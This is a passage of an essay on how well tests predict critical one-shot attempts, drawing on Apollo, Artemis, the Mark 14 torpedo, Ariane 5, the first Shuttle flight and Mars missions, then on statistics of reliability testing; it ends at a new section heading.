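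The engineers now knew what had broken but not why. They ran fuel through igniter lines at higher pressures and flow rates than a mission would involve and shook them harder, but the lines held. They suspected the bellows, flexible accordion-like sections near each end, and found that the flow could make these buzz, but the lines still held. Finally they put eight lines in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them at normal rates. All eight broke within 100 seconds, each time in a bellows section.

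On the ground, frost and liquefied air had formed on the very cold lines and damped their vibration. In space there was no air to form this layer. Every earlier test at ordinary air pressure, however severe, had therefore made the lines look stronger than they were. The engineers fixed the problem by replacing the bellows with bends in the pipe.

The pogo had a different cause. Late in the first stage's burn, the engines' pulses, at about 5.5 per second, had come close to the rate at which the rocket naturally vibrated. NASA's investigators found that two of the five engines had also accidentally been tuned to the same frequency, which made the pogo worse. More than 1,000 people from government and industry worked on the problem. They tuned the engines to different frequencies and put pockets of helium in the oxygen lines to act as shock absorbers. In August 1968, crews in Mississippi successfully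 fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new fuel lines.

The diagnosis of the fuel line failure was much better than most programs get. The engineers could reproduce the failure at will and explain why earlier tests had missed it. The evidence on pogo was weaker because a stage clamped to a test stand does not vibrate like a complete rocket in flight, so the engineers had to rely more on mathematical models. Their repair worked on the first stage, but pogo recurred in the second stage of Apollo 13 in 1970 and shut down the center engine early.

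### Putting a crew on the third Saturn V

NASA's plan of November 1967 called for a third uncrewed Saturn V flight. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston center responsible for the spacecraft, also argued for one. Yet on 24 April 1968, less than three weeks after Apollo 6, the program director, Samuel Phillips, recommended putting a crew on the third rocket. NASA's administrator, James Webb, approved the recommendation three days later.

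Webb's approval was conditional. If engineers could not solve the rocket's problems in time, the third Saturn V would fly with a dummy spacecraft instead. After the August firings, managers reviewed each Apollo 6 problem and its repair again on 19 September, and Mueller then recommended going ahead. Dieter Grau, a quality manager at Marshall, still felt uneasy at a meeting where everyone else seemed ready. Von Braun let Grau's staff check the entire vehicle once more, and they found many small errors.

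Mueller's 1963 memo had asked for two successful flights before a crewed one, and Apollo 6 is hard to count as a success. Even two successes would have been weak statistical evidence. Instead of flying another full-scale test, NASA relied on its understanding of what had gone wrong and on ground tests of the repairs, so the first Saturn V to fly with both repairs carried a crew of three.

By then the mission had also become more ambitious. The lunar module was behind schedule, so in August George Low, the spacecraft manager in Houston, proposed sending the command and service modules to the Moon without it. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968, and the repaired parts worked. The first stage's data showed no sign of the lengthwise shaking.

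### Approaching the landing in steps

From Apollo 7 onward, each flight put a crew into one or two new situations and reused what earlier flights had already tried.

| Flight | Launched | Crew | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | None | Complete Saturn V; re-entry at nearly lunar-return speed |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | None | Lunar module, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | None | Second trial of the Saturn V |
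| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Three | Crew in the redesigned command module, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Three | Crew on a Saturn V; orbit around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Three | Crew in the lunar module, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Three | Lunar module flown near the Moon's surface |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Three | Landing on the Moon and taking off again |

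Some steps were larger than others. Apollo 7's crew could return from Earth orbit fairly quickly if something broke, but Apollo 8's crew was days from home and depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. They had no lander to provide a backup engine. Apollo 13's crew later used their lander's engine this way after an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lander with people inside, in the greater safety of Earth orbit. Two of its crew fired the lander's engines, flew it away from the command module and docked again.

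Apollo 10 took the lander to about nine miles above the Moon. Two astronauts dropped the descent stage, fired the ascent stage and rejoined the command module in lunar orbit. The flight was Apollo's closest thing to a full rehearsal, but it left out the final descent, the touchdown and the takeoff from the surface. No Apollo lander had done any of these, with or without a crew, before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin's landing.

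The program had tested many of the pieces separately. Robotic Surveyor spacecraft had landed and shown that the ground would bear a lander's weight. Armstrong had practiced in a flying trainer on Earth, and both of the lander's engines had fired in space. Even so, the last few minutes brought surprises. The lander's computer repeatedly signaled an overload, and the automatic landing system was heading for a crater full of boulders. Armstrong took over and flew to a clearer spot.

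Apollo 11's landing was therefore a critical attempt without a full-scale test. But after the seven flights from Apollo 4 to Apollo 10, only a small part of the mission was new, and a skilled pilot was on board to deal with it.

### Artemis I and the heat shield

Apollo's successor program, Artemis, also began with uncrewed flight. In November 2022, NASA launched Artemis I, the first flight of its Space Launch System rocket, and sent an Orion capsule around the Moon. The capsule returned safely, and its cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. But engineers found that the heat shield had lost material in more than 100 places, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. Flying debris could also have damaged the parachutes.

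The shield's outer layer is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it heats up, carrying heat off with it. This process also produces gas. NASA traced the damage to Orion's skip entry, in which the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose back out and then made its final descent. Between the dips, the heating decreased. The shield was still hot enough to produce gas, but it was forming char too slowly to let the gas out. Pressure built up inside, the material cracked, and pieces broke away.

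Before the flight, NASA had tried to reproduce a skip entry on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion met. The extra heat produced porous char, which let the gas escape and so happened to protect the shield, just as the air in the laboratory had protected Apollo's fuel lines. Von Braun had credited the Saturn V's reliability partly to testing parts in somewhat worse conditions than they would meet in flight. That practice is usually sensible, but it assumes that engineers know which conditions are worse.

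A short uncrewed test flight of Orion in 2014 didn't help either, because that capsule's heat shield was built differently. Workers had filled about 300,000 small honeycomb cells with Avcoat by hand. For later capsules, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, switched to fewer than 200 large blocks of the material. Leonard David of Space.com reports that this cut the application time to a quarter of what it had been.

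The investigators had much more evidence than Apollo's engineers because they had the shield itself. They cut about 200 samples from it and found no cracks in the patches of Avcoat that had been porous before the flight. They also ran 121 heating tests, and an improved facility let them match flight conditions closely enough to crack the material on the ground. An independent team reviewed the evidence for three months and agreed about the cause.

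Artemis I had revealed other faults. Bolts between the crew capsule and the service module had melted and eroded more than expected, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reports 24 disturbances in the power system, which NASA attributed to radiation.

NASA could redesign the shield or change how Orion returned to Earth. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss* noted that NASA had few options because the shield for the next flight already existed. NASA kept that shield and shortened the distance Orion would fly between entering the atmosphere and landing. Later capsules would get a more porous Avcoat.

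The best-known critic of this choice was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had done heat shield research at NASA. He argued that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough to predict how the shield would behave, and should not fly a crew on it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* points out that NASA also did not send another Orion through a real re-entry first. The first full-scale trial of the new return path would therefore have people on board, as the first full-scale trial of the repairs did on Apollo 8. NASA replied that it could now reproduce the damage, and that a crew on Artemis I would have been safe despite it.

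Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts, flew around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost much less material than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that this matched the ground tests done after Artemis I. The safe landing alone would have done little to resolve the dispute, since Artemis I had landed safely too. The match with the ground tests is better evidence that the engineers had found the right cause. It does not really settle whether they knew enough beforehand to justify the risk, and one flight provides little evidence of how much margin they had.

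### Artemis III and the number of firsts

Until early 2026, NASA planned to go straight from Artemis II's trip around the Moon to a landing on Artemis III. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, called this plan high risk. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reported that one reason was a "stacking of firsts". The lander, a version of SpaceX's Starship, had never carried a crew and would have to refuel in space, which nobody had done on close to that scale. Orion's first docking with the lander would take place in lunar orbit. The astronauts would wear new spacesuits and land near the Moon's south pole, where nobody had been.

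Apollo 4 also had several firsts, including a new launch site, two new rocket stages and a new kind of re-entry. Mueller deliberately combined them so that NASA would learn about them sooner, which he could do because nobody was aboard. Under the old plan for Artemis III, a crew would have been aboard, a quarter of a million miles from Earth, when NASA first had the chance to learn how the pieces worked together.

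On 27 February 2026, two days after the panel published its report, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, turned Artemis III into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. Futurism's *NASA Has No Plan to Rescue Lunar Astronauts in Case of Emergency* quotes him saying NASA needed to "chunk it into achievable objectives". The new mission resembles Apollo 9. It carries a crew, but, as von Braun pointed out about Apollo, astronauts in trouble can get home much more easily from Earth orbit than from a path to the Moon.

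NASA (2026) plans a flight of about 14 days with four astronauts. Blue Origin, the second company building a lander, will first launch a test version of its Blue Moon. Orion will dock with it, and the crew will spend about two days checking its cabin, controls and life support. SpaceX will then launch a test version of Starship for a docking of up to two hours. The crew will not enter Starship, so NASA will learn much less about living conditions aboard it than aboard Blue Moon.

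The safety panel welcomed the change but remained worried about Artemis IV. At its meeting on 22 October 2026, members pointed out that the landing would still depend on untried refueling and on new landers in difficult terrain. Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, said the panel had heard that a Starship landing would take 22 launches to fuel. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that it would take six to eight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA's inspector general had estimated 10 to 20 in March. Because these estimates differ so much, a test of the refueling seems especially valuable. SpaceX plans a first demonstration in early 2027.

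NASA changed the landing plan again the next day. According to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*, which summarizes the agency's announcement, Starship will now meet Orion in Earth orbit on the landing mission too, and push it to the Moon. That makes the Artemis III docking a closer rehearsal for the docking on the landing mission, although pushing a crewed Orion to the Moon is another step that has never been done. Blue Origin will use three extra rocket stages to avoid refueling on its first crewed landing.

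In October 2026, officials were aiming to launch Artemis III in the summer of 2027 but had not set a firm date (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). On 10 November, Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026) reported that the first landing was still due in 2028. NASA will wait for test results before deciding which company's lander goes first.

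Each company must also land on the Moon once without a crew, which Apollo never did. SpaceX plans its attempt for late 2027. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that SpaceX's original contract required only a "skeleton" of the lander, which did not have to leave the surface again. NASA now requires the lander to restart its engine after touching down. But Precourt said in October that it still did not have to fly back to lunar orbit, so the first Artemis lander to make that trip may have astronauts inside.

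## Programs whose test was missing or unlike the real attempt

Apollo 11's crew faced only a few minutes of flight that nobody had rehearsed. Other programs have reached the critical attempt with much larger gaps in their testing, sometimes to save money and sometimes because nobody could reproduce the real conditions. The results have ranged from nearly two years of unreliable torpedoes to a successful landing on Mars.

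### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 as their main torpedo. Its designers wanted it to pass beneath an enemy ship, where its secret Mark 6 exploder would sense the ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, an impact mechanism in the same exploder would set off the warhead. The depth control, the magnetic sensor and the impact mechanism all had serious faults. According to Matthews (2011), *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, the Navy did not fix all three until 21 months into the war.

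The Navy had tested the Mark 14 a great deal at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, but almost always in ways that let it recover the torpedo. Each one cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to a history published by the Naval Submarine League. Crews therefore replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo pushed out at the end of its run so that it would float. In fleet exercises, they set torpedoes to run under the target so that neither would be damaged. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, nobody asked how far under the target the torpedoes were running.

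The magnetic exploder had one round of destructive testing, off Newport in May 1926. The U.S. Naval Institute records that the station's staff fired two Mark 10 torpedoes, an older type. One sank an old submarine. The other passed underneath without exploding, and a photograph of it is in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test*. The Bureau considered the test a success and did not repeat it before the war.

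The depth fault was harder to see. The Mark 14 measured its depth by water pressure, but water flowing past a torpedo changes the pressure on its skin in proportion to the square of the torpedo's speed. At 45 knots, this adds the equivalent of 88 feet of depth to the pressure at the tip of the nose. Near the tail, where the Mark 14 had its sensor, the pressure is lower than in still water. The sensor therefore gave too shallow a reading, and the torpedo steered itself deeper.

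Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head, which also worked by pressure. The recorder happened to sit where the flow lowered the pressure almost as much as it did at the depth control, so it showed roughly the set depth when the torpedo was running deeper. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water would not have revealed the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving. The latest warheads were also heavier than the exercise heads, so the torpedoes ran even deeper in combat.

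Newport could also measure a torpedo's depth more directly, by firing it through a net and seeing where the hole was. But the nets rarely hung straight, so when the net and the recorder gave different depths, the staff believed the recorder. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads, a sign that they had hit the bottom. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to evidence of poor maintenance.

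Submarine crews soon suspected that their torpedoes were running too deep. In June 1942, the submarine command in Australia fired several through fishing nets and found that they ran about 11 feet deeper than set. The Bureau criticized the method, but it investigated again after the head of the Navy intervened, and in August it acknowledged an error of 10 feet.

Correcting the depth revealed a problem with the magnetic exploder. Torpedoes now ran shallower and entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, so some exploded as much as 50 feet short. The exploder also depended on the angle of the earth's magnetic field, which is steep at Newport and much flatter near the equator. Newport had done most of its tests at one magnetic latitude. In the summer of 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to disable the magnetic feature.

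Crews then had to rely on direct hits, and many of those were duds. Newport had taken the impact mechanism from slower torpedoes. Raising the speed from 33.5 to 46.3 knots nearly doubled the forces in a head-on collision, which could bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so a glancing hit was more likely to work than a direct one. That July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but failed to sink it. Submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, took apart a dud, and fixed the problem with lighter parts.

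Combat reports had been a poor substitute for this kind of test, because a captain looking through a periscope at night could easily mistake a dud for a miss. One report from mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired from submarines based at Pearl Harbor.

The Navy could have found most of these faults before the war by firing torpedoes at a net and a cliff, if it had been willing to destroy some expensive torpedoes. Faults in the magnetic exploder were harder to find, since a torpedo that worked off Newport could still fail near the equator. Because each fault hid the next, the Navy would have needed several rounds of firing and repair. In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, told Newport that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tested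 it in conditions as close to battle as possible.

According to the Naval Submarine League's account, the German navy went to war with almost the same set of torpedo faults. Newport's secrecy and its monopoly on American torpedoes are therefore probably not the whole explanation for the American failures.

### Ariane 5's guidance units

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Both of its guidance units, which measured the rocket's movements, had shut down. The units were nearly identical to those on the older Ariane 4, which had worked well.

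The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the shutdown to software that aligned the units before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

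The software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup had done the same a moment earlier, because it was running the same software on the same data. The active unit then sent diagnostic information, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that hadn't happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

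Engineers had foreseen this type of error and had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four of them but not the other three, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right, on Ariane 4, about the variable that later overflowed.

The supplier had tested the units in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce. But it had never tested them with a simulated Ariane 5 flight, because the project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification.

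The project had a second chance to catch the error in its simulations of complete flights, which used a good deal of real equipment. These were originally going to include the guidance units, but in 1992 the project replaced the units with software models. The models simulated working units, so they were unlikely to reveal that a real one would stop. The project reasoned that the units had already qualified on their own and that the test equipment could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these points as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. The purpose of the simulations was to find out whether the whole system worked, so a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better.

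This is the clearest of the four cases where a feasible test would have caught the fault, and the test did not need to be full-scale. The supplier could have put one unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight. The board concluded that this would have exposed the failure, and simulations after the accident reproduced it exactly.

The launch was in some respects a full-scale test. It carried no crew, and engineers learned exactly what had gone wrong, partly because searchers recovered both guidance units. But the rocket was carrying four scientific satellites, so the European Space Agency lost a real mission to an error that a laboratory test could have found.

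### The first Space Shuttle flight

When NASA began detailed development of the Space Shuttle in 1972, it decided to put a crew on the first orbital flight. Wallace, Austin and colleagues, who worked on verifying the Shuttle's launch performance, note that earlier launch vehicles had generally gone through uncrewed test flights and had simpler shapes.

Instead of making such a flight, NASA relied mostly on prediction. The orbiter had to enter the atmosphere like a spacecraft and land like an airplane, and no winged vehicle had flown through that whole range of speeds. *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, by Young, Underwood and colleagues, describes a 46,000-hour wind-tunnel program, the largest anyone had attempted. In 1977, crews also released a prototype from the back of a Boeing 747 and glided it to a landing. Those flights covered the last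 few minutes of a mission but not launch or reentry.

*Columbia* launched on 12 April 1981 and landed safely two days later. At lift-off, the solid rocket boosters produced a pressure wave that shook the orbiter harder than engineers had expected from their calculations and scale-model tests. *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment* (Wu and Zipay, 2021) reports that accelerations in the cockpit swung between −2 and +3.5 g. A metal strut supporting a propellant tank in the nose buckled. Two other struts may have buckled and sprung back into shape, though inspectors saw no sign of it. The wave also pushed the body flap, a movable panel below the main engines, past the point at which its hydraulics should have broken, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*.

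Early in the return, the orbiter's nose tended to pitch up more than engineers had predicted, and the crew needed that flap to move about twice as far as planned to hold it steady. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* attributes the difference to chemical changes in the air. At those speeds, the air around the orbiter gets so hot that its molecules start to break apart, which changes the pressure on the vehicle's underside. The ground facilities had not reproduced this effect.

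An uncrewed flight would very probably have revealed both problems. The pressure wave would have struck with or without a crew, and NASA had designed the return to run entirely under computer control. Such a flight would have needed extra equipment for the tasks NASA had left to the crew, but it was feasible. In 1988 the Soviet Union flew its own shuttle, Buran, to orbit and back with nobody aboard.

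NASA treated the Shuttle's first four flights as tests and widened its operating range in planned steps. NASA's main aim for the first flight was to get up and down safely. Before the second, engineers increased the water spray that damped the pressure wave and stiffened the struts. The program therefore got its full-scale test and its repairs, but two people's lives depended on the predictions being close enough. The predictions mostly were close enough, and Young and colleagues found excellent agreement with the wind-tunnel predictions over most of the first four flights' speed range.

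### Mars Observer and Curiosity

NASA could have flown the Shuttle without a crew, but it has no way to test a whole Mars mission on Earth. A vacuum chamber can't reproduce months of weightlessness, and no test site has both Martian gravity and air.

Mars Observer, an $813 million orbiter, launched in September 1992 and went silent 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapors seeped past valves during the flight, collected in the plumbing, and reacted violently when controllers prepared the propulsion system for arrival. The transmitters were off at the time, as planned, so investigators had no data from the failure.

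Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the loss in an argument about AI in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He points out that spinning the probe in a centrifuge and running it in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. That is true of the complete spacecraft, but engineers could have tested a valve by itself, leaving it in contact with propellant for eleven months in a laboratory. They could not have seen how the vapor collected in weightlessness, but they might have learned that vapor could leak through the valve. To run that test, though, somebody would first have had to suspect the valve out of all the parts on the spacecraft.

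Curiosity, a rover weighing nearly a ton, landed on Mars in August 2012 by a method that looks risky. A heat shield and a parachute slowed it down, then a rocket-powered platform called the sky crane hovered and lowered it to the ground on cords. Nobody had landed anything that way before. NASA could not rehearse the full sequence, so engineers tested the pieces. They opened the parachute in a very large wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet, and simulated the complete descent many times on computers. They also arranged for the spacecraft to send data during the landing, which Mars Polar Lander had not done.

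Two missions are too few to show that Curiosity's engineers were more careful. A landing system with a one-in-five chance of failure would still probably succeed on its first attempt. Perseverance landed by the same method in 2021, which makes a failure rate that high less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A better-supported difference is where the danger lay. Curiosity's landing was obviously the hard part. It lasted about seven minutes, and engineers could divide it into stages and imitate the important conditions of each. Mars Observer's fault developed over months in plumbing that was supposed to be routine.

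### What makes a gap survivable

Well-understood physics helps, but it is not enough. It helped with Little Boy, whose designers could measure most of what they needed separately. Ariane 5's engineers knew the rocket's trajectory but did not give it to the people testing the guidance units, and the rocket failed. The Shuttle orbiter survived even though NASA had got the physics of very hot air wrong, among other things.

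The Shuttle survived because it had margin. The flap could move further than the predictions called for, and *Columbia* could fly with a buckled strut. Physical structures often bend or wear before they fail completely, but Ariane's guidance units worked perfectly until the number no longer fit into 16 bits, and then both stopped. The duplicate unit was meant to provide margin, but it protected only against random breakdowns, not against an error in the software both units shared.

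It also matters whether somebody can step in. Once submarine captains knew about the 10-foot error, they could set their torpedoes to run shallower, long before the Bureau understood the cause. Ariane's controllers had no time to respond. Controllers of a Mars spacecraft have plenty of time but can act only through a radio link, which may also fail. In November 1982, when the Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never heard from the lander again.

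The right partial test will reveal some faults, such as the torpedo's bent pins and Ariane's overflow. Partial tests probably would not have revealed the Shuttle's pitching problem, at least in the wind tunnels NASA had, or all of what went wrong with Mars Observer. Faults of the first kind can be fatal simply because a program doesn't look for them, which is fairly encouraging for later programs because they can run the missing test.

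These cases are a biased sample, so they can't show how often untested systems fail. Ariane 501 and Mars Observer are well known because they failed and official inquiries then worked out why. *Columbia*'s buckled strut is much less known, though a slightly stronger pressure wave might have led to an inquiry there too. Programs that skipped a test and had no trouble leave hardly any record.

Hindsight also distorts these cases. After an accident, investigators can usually name a test that would have caught the fault, but the engineers had to choose beforehand among far more possible tests than they could run. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviewers on such a program deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. To judge the 1992 decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar shortcuts the project took without harm, and nobody seems to have counted them.

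### Judging whether a test is like the real thing

All of these programs ran tests. Newport fired torpedoes constantly, and Ariane's engineers repeatedly simulated complete flights. The programs' mistake was to infer from successful tests that the system would work in the real attempt. That inference holds only if the test was like the real attempt in every respect that matters, and no single test can establish that.

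The central argument of the sociologist Trevor Pinch's 1993 article *"Testing—One, Two, Three … Testing!"* is that engineers can use a test to project how a technology will behave in actual use only if they judge the two situations to be similar. Any two situations are similar in some ways and different in others, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. People who dislike a test result can therefore challenge it without disputing the measurements, by arguing that the test was too unlike actual use.

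*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of American nuclear missile guidance, describes a long-running dispute over whether test flights showed how accurate missiles would be in a war. The Air Force tested its intercontinental missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, they would have flown north over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union. Critics argued that small differences in gravity along the wartime route could push every missile off target in the same direction, and that technicians prepared test missiles more carefully than anyone could in a war. Defenders replied that the laws of physics are the same in every direction and that they had mapped the earth's gravity well enough to correct for the differences.

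Some of the critics favored bomber aircraft and had an obvious interest in making missiles look doubtful, just as the missile builders had an obvious interest in making them look reliable. MacKenzie also noticed that the most certain people tended to be those who were committed to the missile program but did not work on guidance themselves. The specialists who produced the accuracy figures were less certain because they knew more about the figures' weaknesses, and outsiders hostile to the program distrusted the figures too. He called this pattern the "certainty trough".

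Bird-strike tests on airliner engines have the same problem. Before an engine can enter service, its manufacturer has to show regulators that it can cope with birds. The manufacturer does this by firing dead birds into the running engine from a gas-powered cannon. John Downer examined these tests in *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007). Engineers have to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the fan. They have also debated replacing real birds with artificial ones. A standard dummy would make results easier to repeat and compare between laboratories, but it would be less like a bird. Downer argues that these two aims conflict, and that no measurement settles how much of one to give up for the other.

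Whether a test is like the real attempt can be checked against facts, even when people disagree and one side has more influence. The Bureau of Ordnance and the submariners argued bitterly about depth, but the torpedoes were running about 10 feet too deep, and a net could show it. Unlike the depth recorder, the net did not depend on water pressure, so it could not repeat the recorder's error. A second measurement that works in a different way is one of the better defenses against a test that is wrong in the same way as the thing it tests.

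Understanding the cause of a failure also helps engineers see what a test must reproduce. Once they knew why air had protected Apollo's fuel lines, they knew they had to test the lines in a vacuum, and NASA learned something similar about heating rates from Artemis I's damaged heat shield. In both cases, though, they learned which difference between test and flight mattered only after a flight had gone wrong.

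Bird tests can also be checked against experience, because airliners often hit real birds. If the test birds are too small or strike the engine in the wrong place, regulators can learn this from the service record and change the rules. The missile builders had no such check, because the only complete trial of a missile's accuracy on the route over the Arctic would have been a nuclear attack. The two sides of the argument about gravity could keep refining their cases, but they had no acceptable way to find out who was right.

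## How much a passed test proves

Even when everyone agrees that a test is like the real attempt, how much a pass should reassure engineers depends on what they are worried about. A torpedo might fail because one of its seals happened to leak, or because every torpedo of its type runs ten feet too deep. To find out how often a sound design fails by chance, as with the leaking seal, engineers mostly count trials. A single trial can come close to settling whether the design has a fatal flaw, such as the depth error, but engineers can also run a thousand trials and learn nothing about it.

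### Failures by chance

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one attempt. If *p* stays the same and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of passing *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long run of passes would be surprising if *p* were high, so statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the 95 percent upper bound. To find it, they set the chance of the clean record to exactly 5 percent:

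(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Passes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A program needs 59 passes in a row to bring the bound on its failure rate down to 5 percent, and very few programs can afford 59 full-scale tests. If both uncrewed Saturn V flights had gone perfectly, the count alone would still have been consistent with a rocket that failed three times out of four. Nobody would have believed the Saturn V was that unreliable, because ground tests, in-flight measurements and knowledge of earlier rockets gave reasons to doubt it. A high bound means that there have been too few trials to rule out a high failure rate, not that the system is likely to fail.

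Regulators use the same arithmetic. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) uses a looser standard, ruling out only failure rates that would produce the observed record less than 20 percent of the time. For a rocket with two successes and no failures, it gives an upper limit of 55 percent and a reference value of 28 percent for the probability of failure.

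### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Some safety-critical equipment on airliners is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many other critical systems.

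Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the person assessing it began with no particular opinion about its failure rate. Under simple assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To get even odds of it surviving a billion hours, engineers would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, after 1,000 hours without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident only that it would survive about the next 53 hours.

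An assessor who starts with a high opinion of the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers can test it for only 1,000 hours. The assessor has to believe before the test that the chance is 46 percent, because passing the test adds only four points.

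In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take if engineers ran many copies at once. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure was more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Testing is much faster for a system that acts rarely in use but can run through its test cases quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second.

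Redundancy can protect against software failures less than expected, because separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. Three teams can each write a version, with the majority answer used. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Ariane 5's two guidance units were an extreme case, since they ran identical software.

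Engineers can't easily check for independence by testing either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably turn up no shared failures. If the engineers then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that nearly twelve times as much testing of a command and control system increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired system for a long time to be confident that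 it is even as reliable as it was before.

American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew the switches were this reliable because many copies had been in service for years. A program can't learn how reliable its system is that way if the first failure would be a catastrophe.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate far more testing, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the software that judged the answers was correct. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, which they had never proposed because the limit depends on the system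 and the available evidence.

### Looking for a fatal flaw

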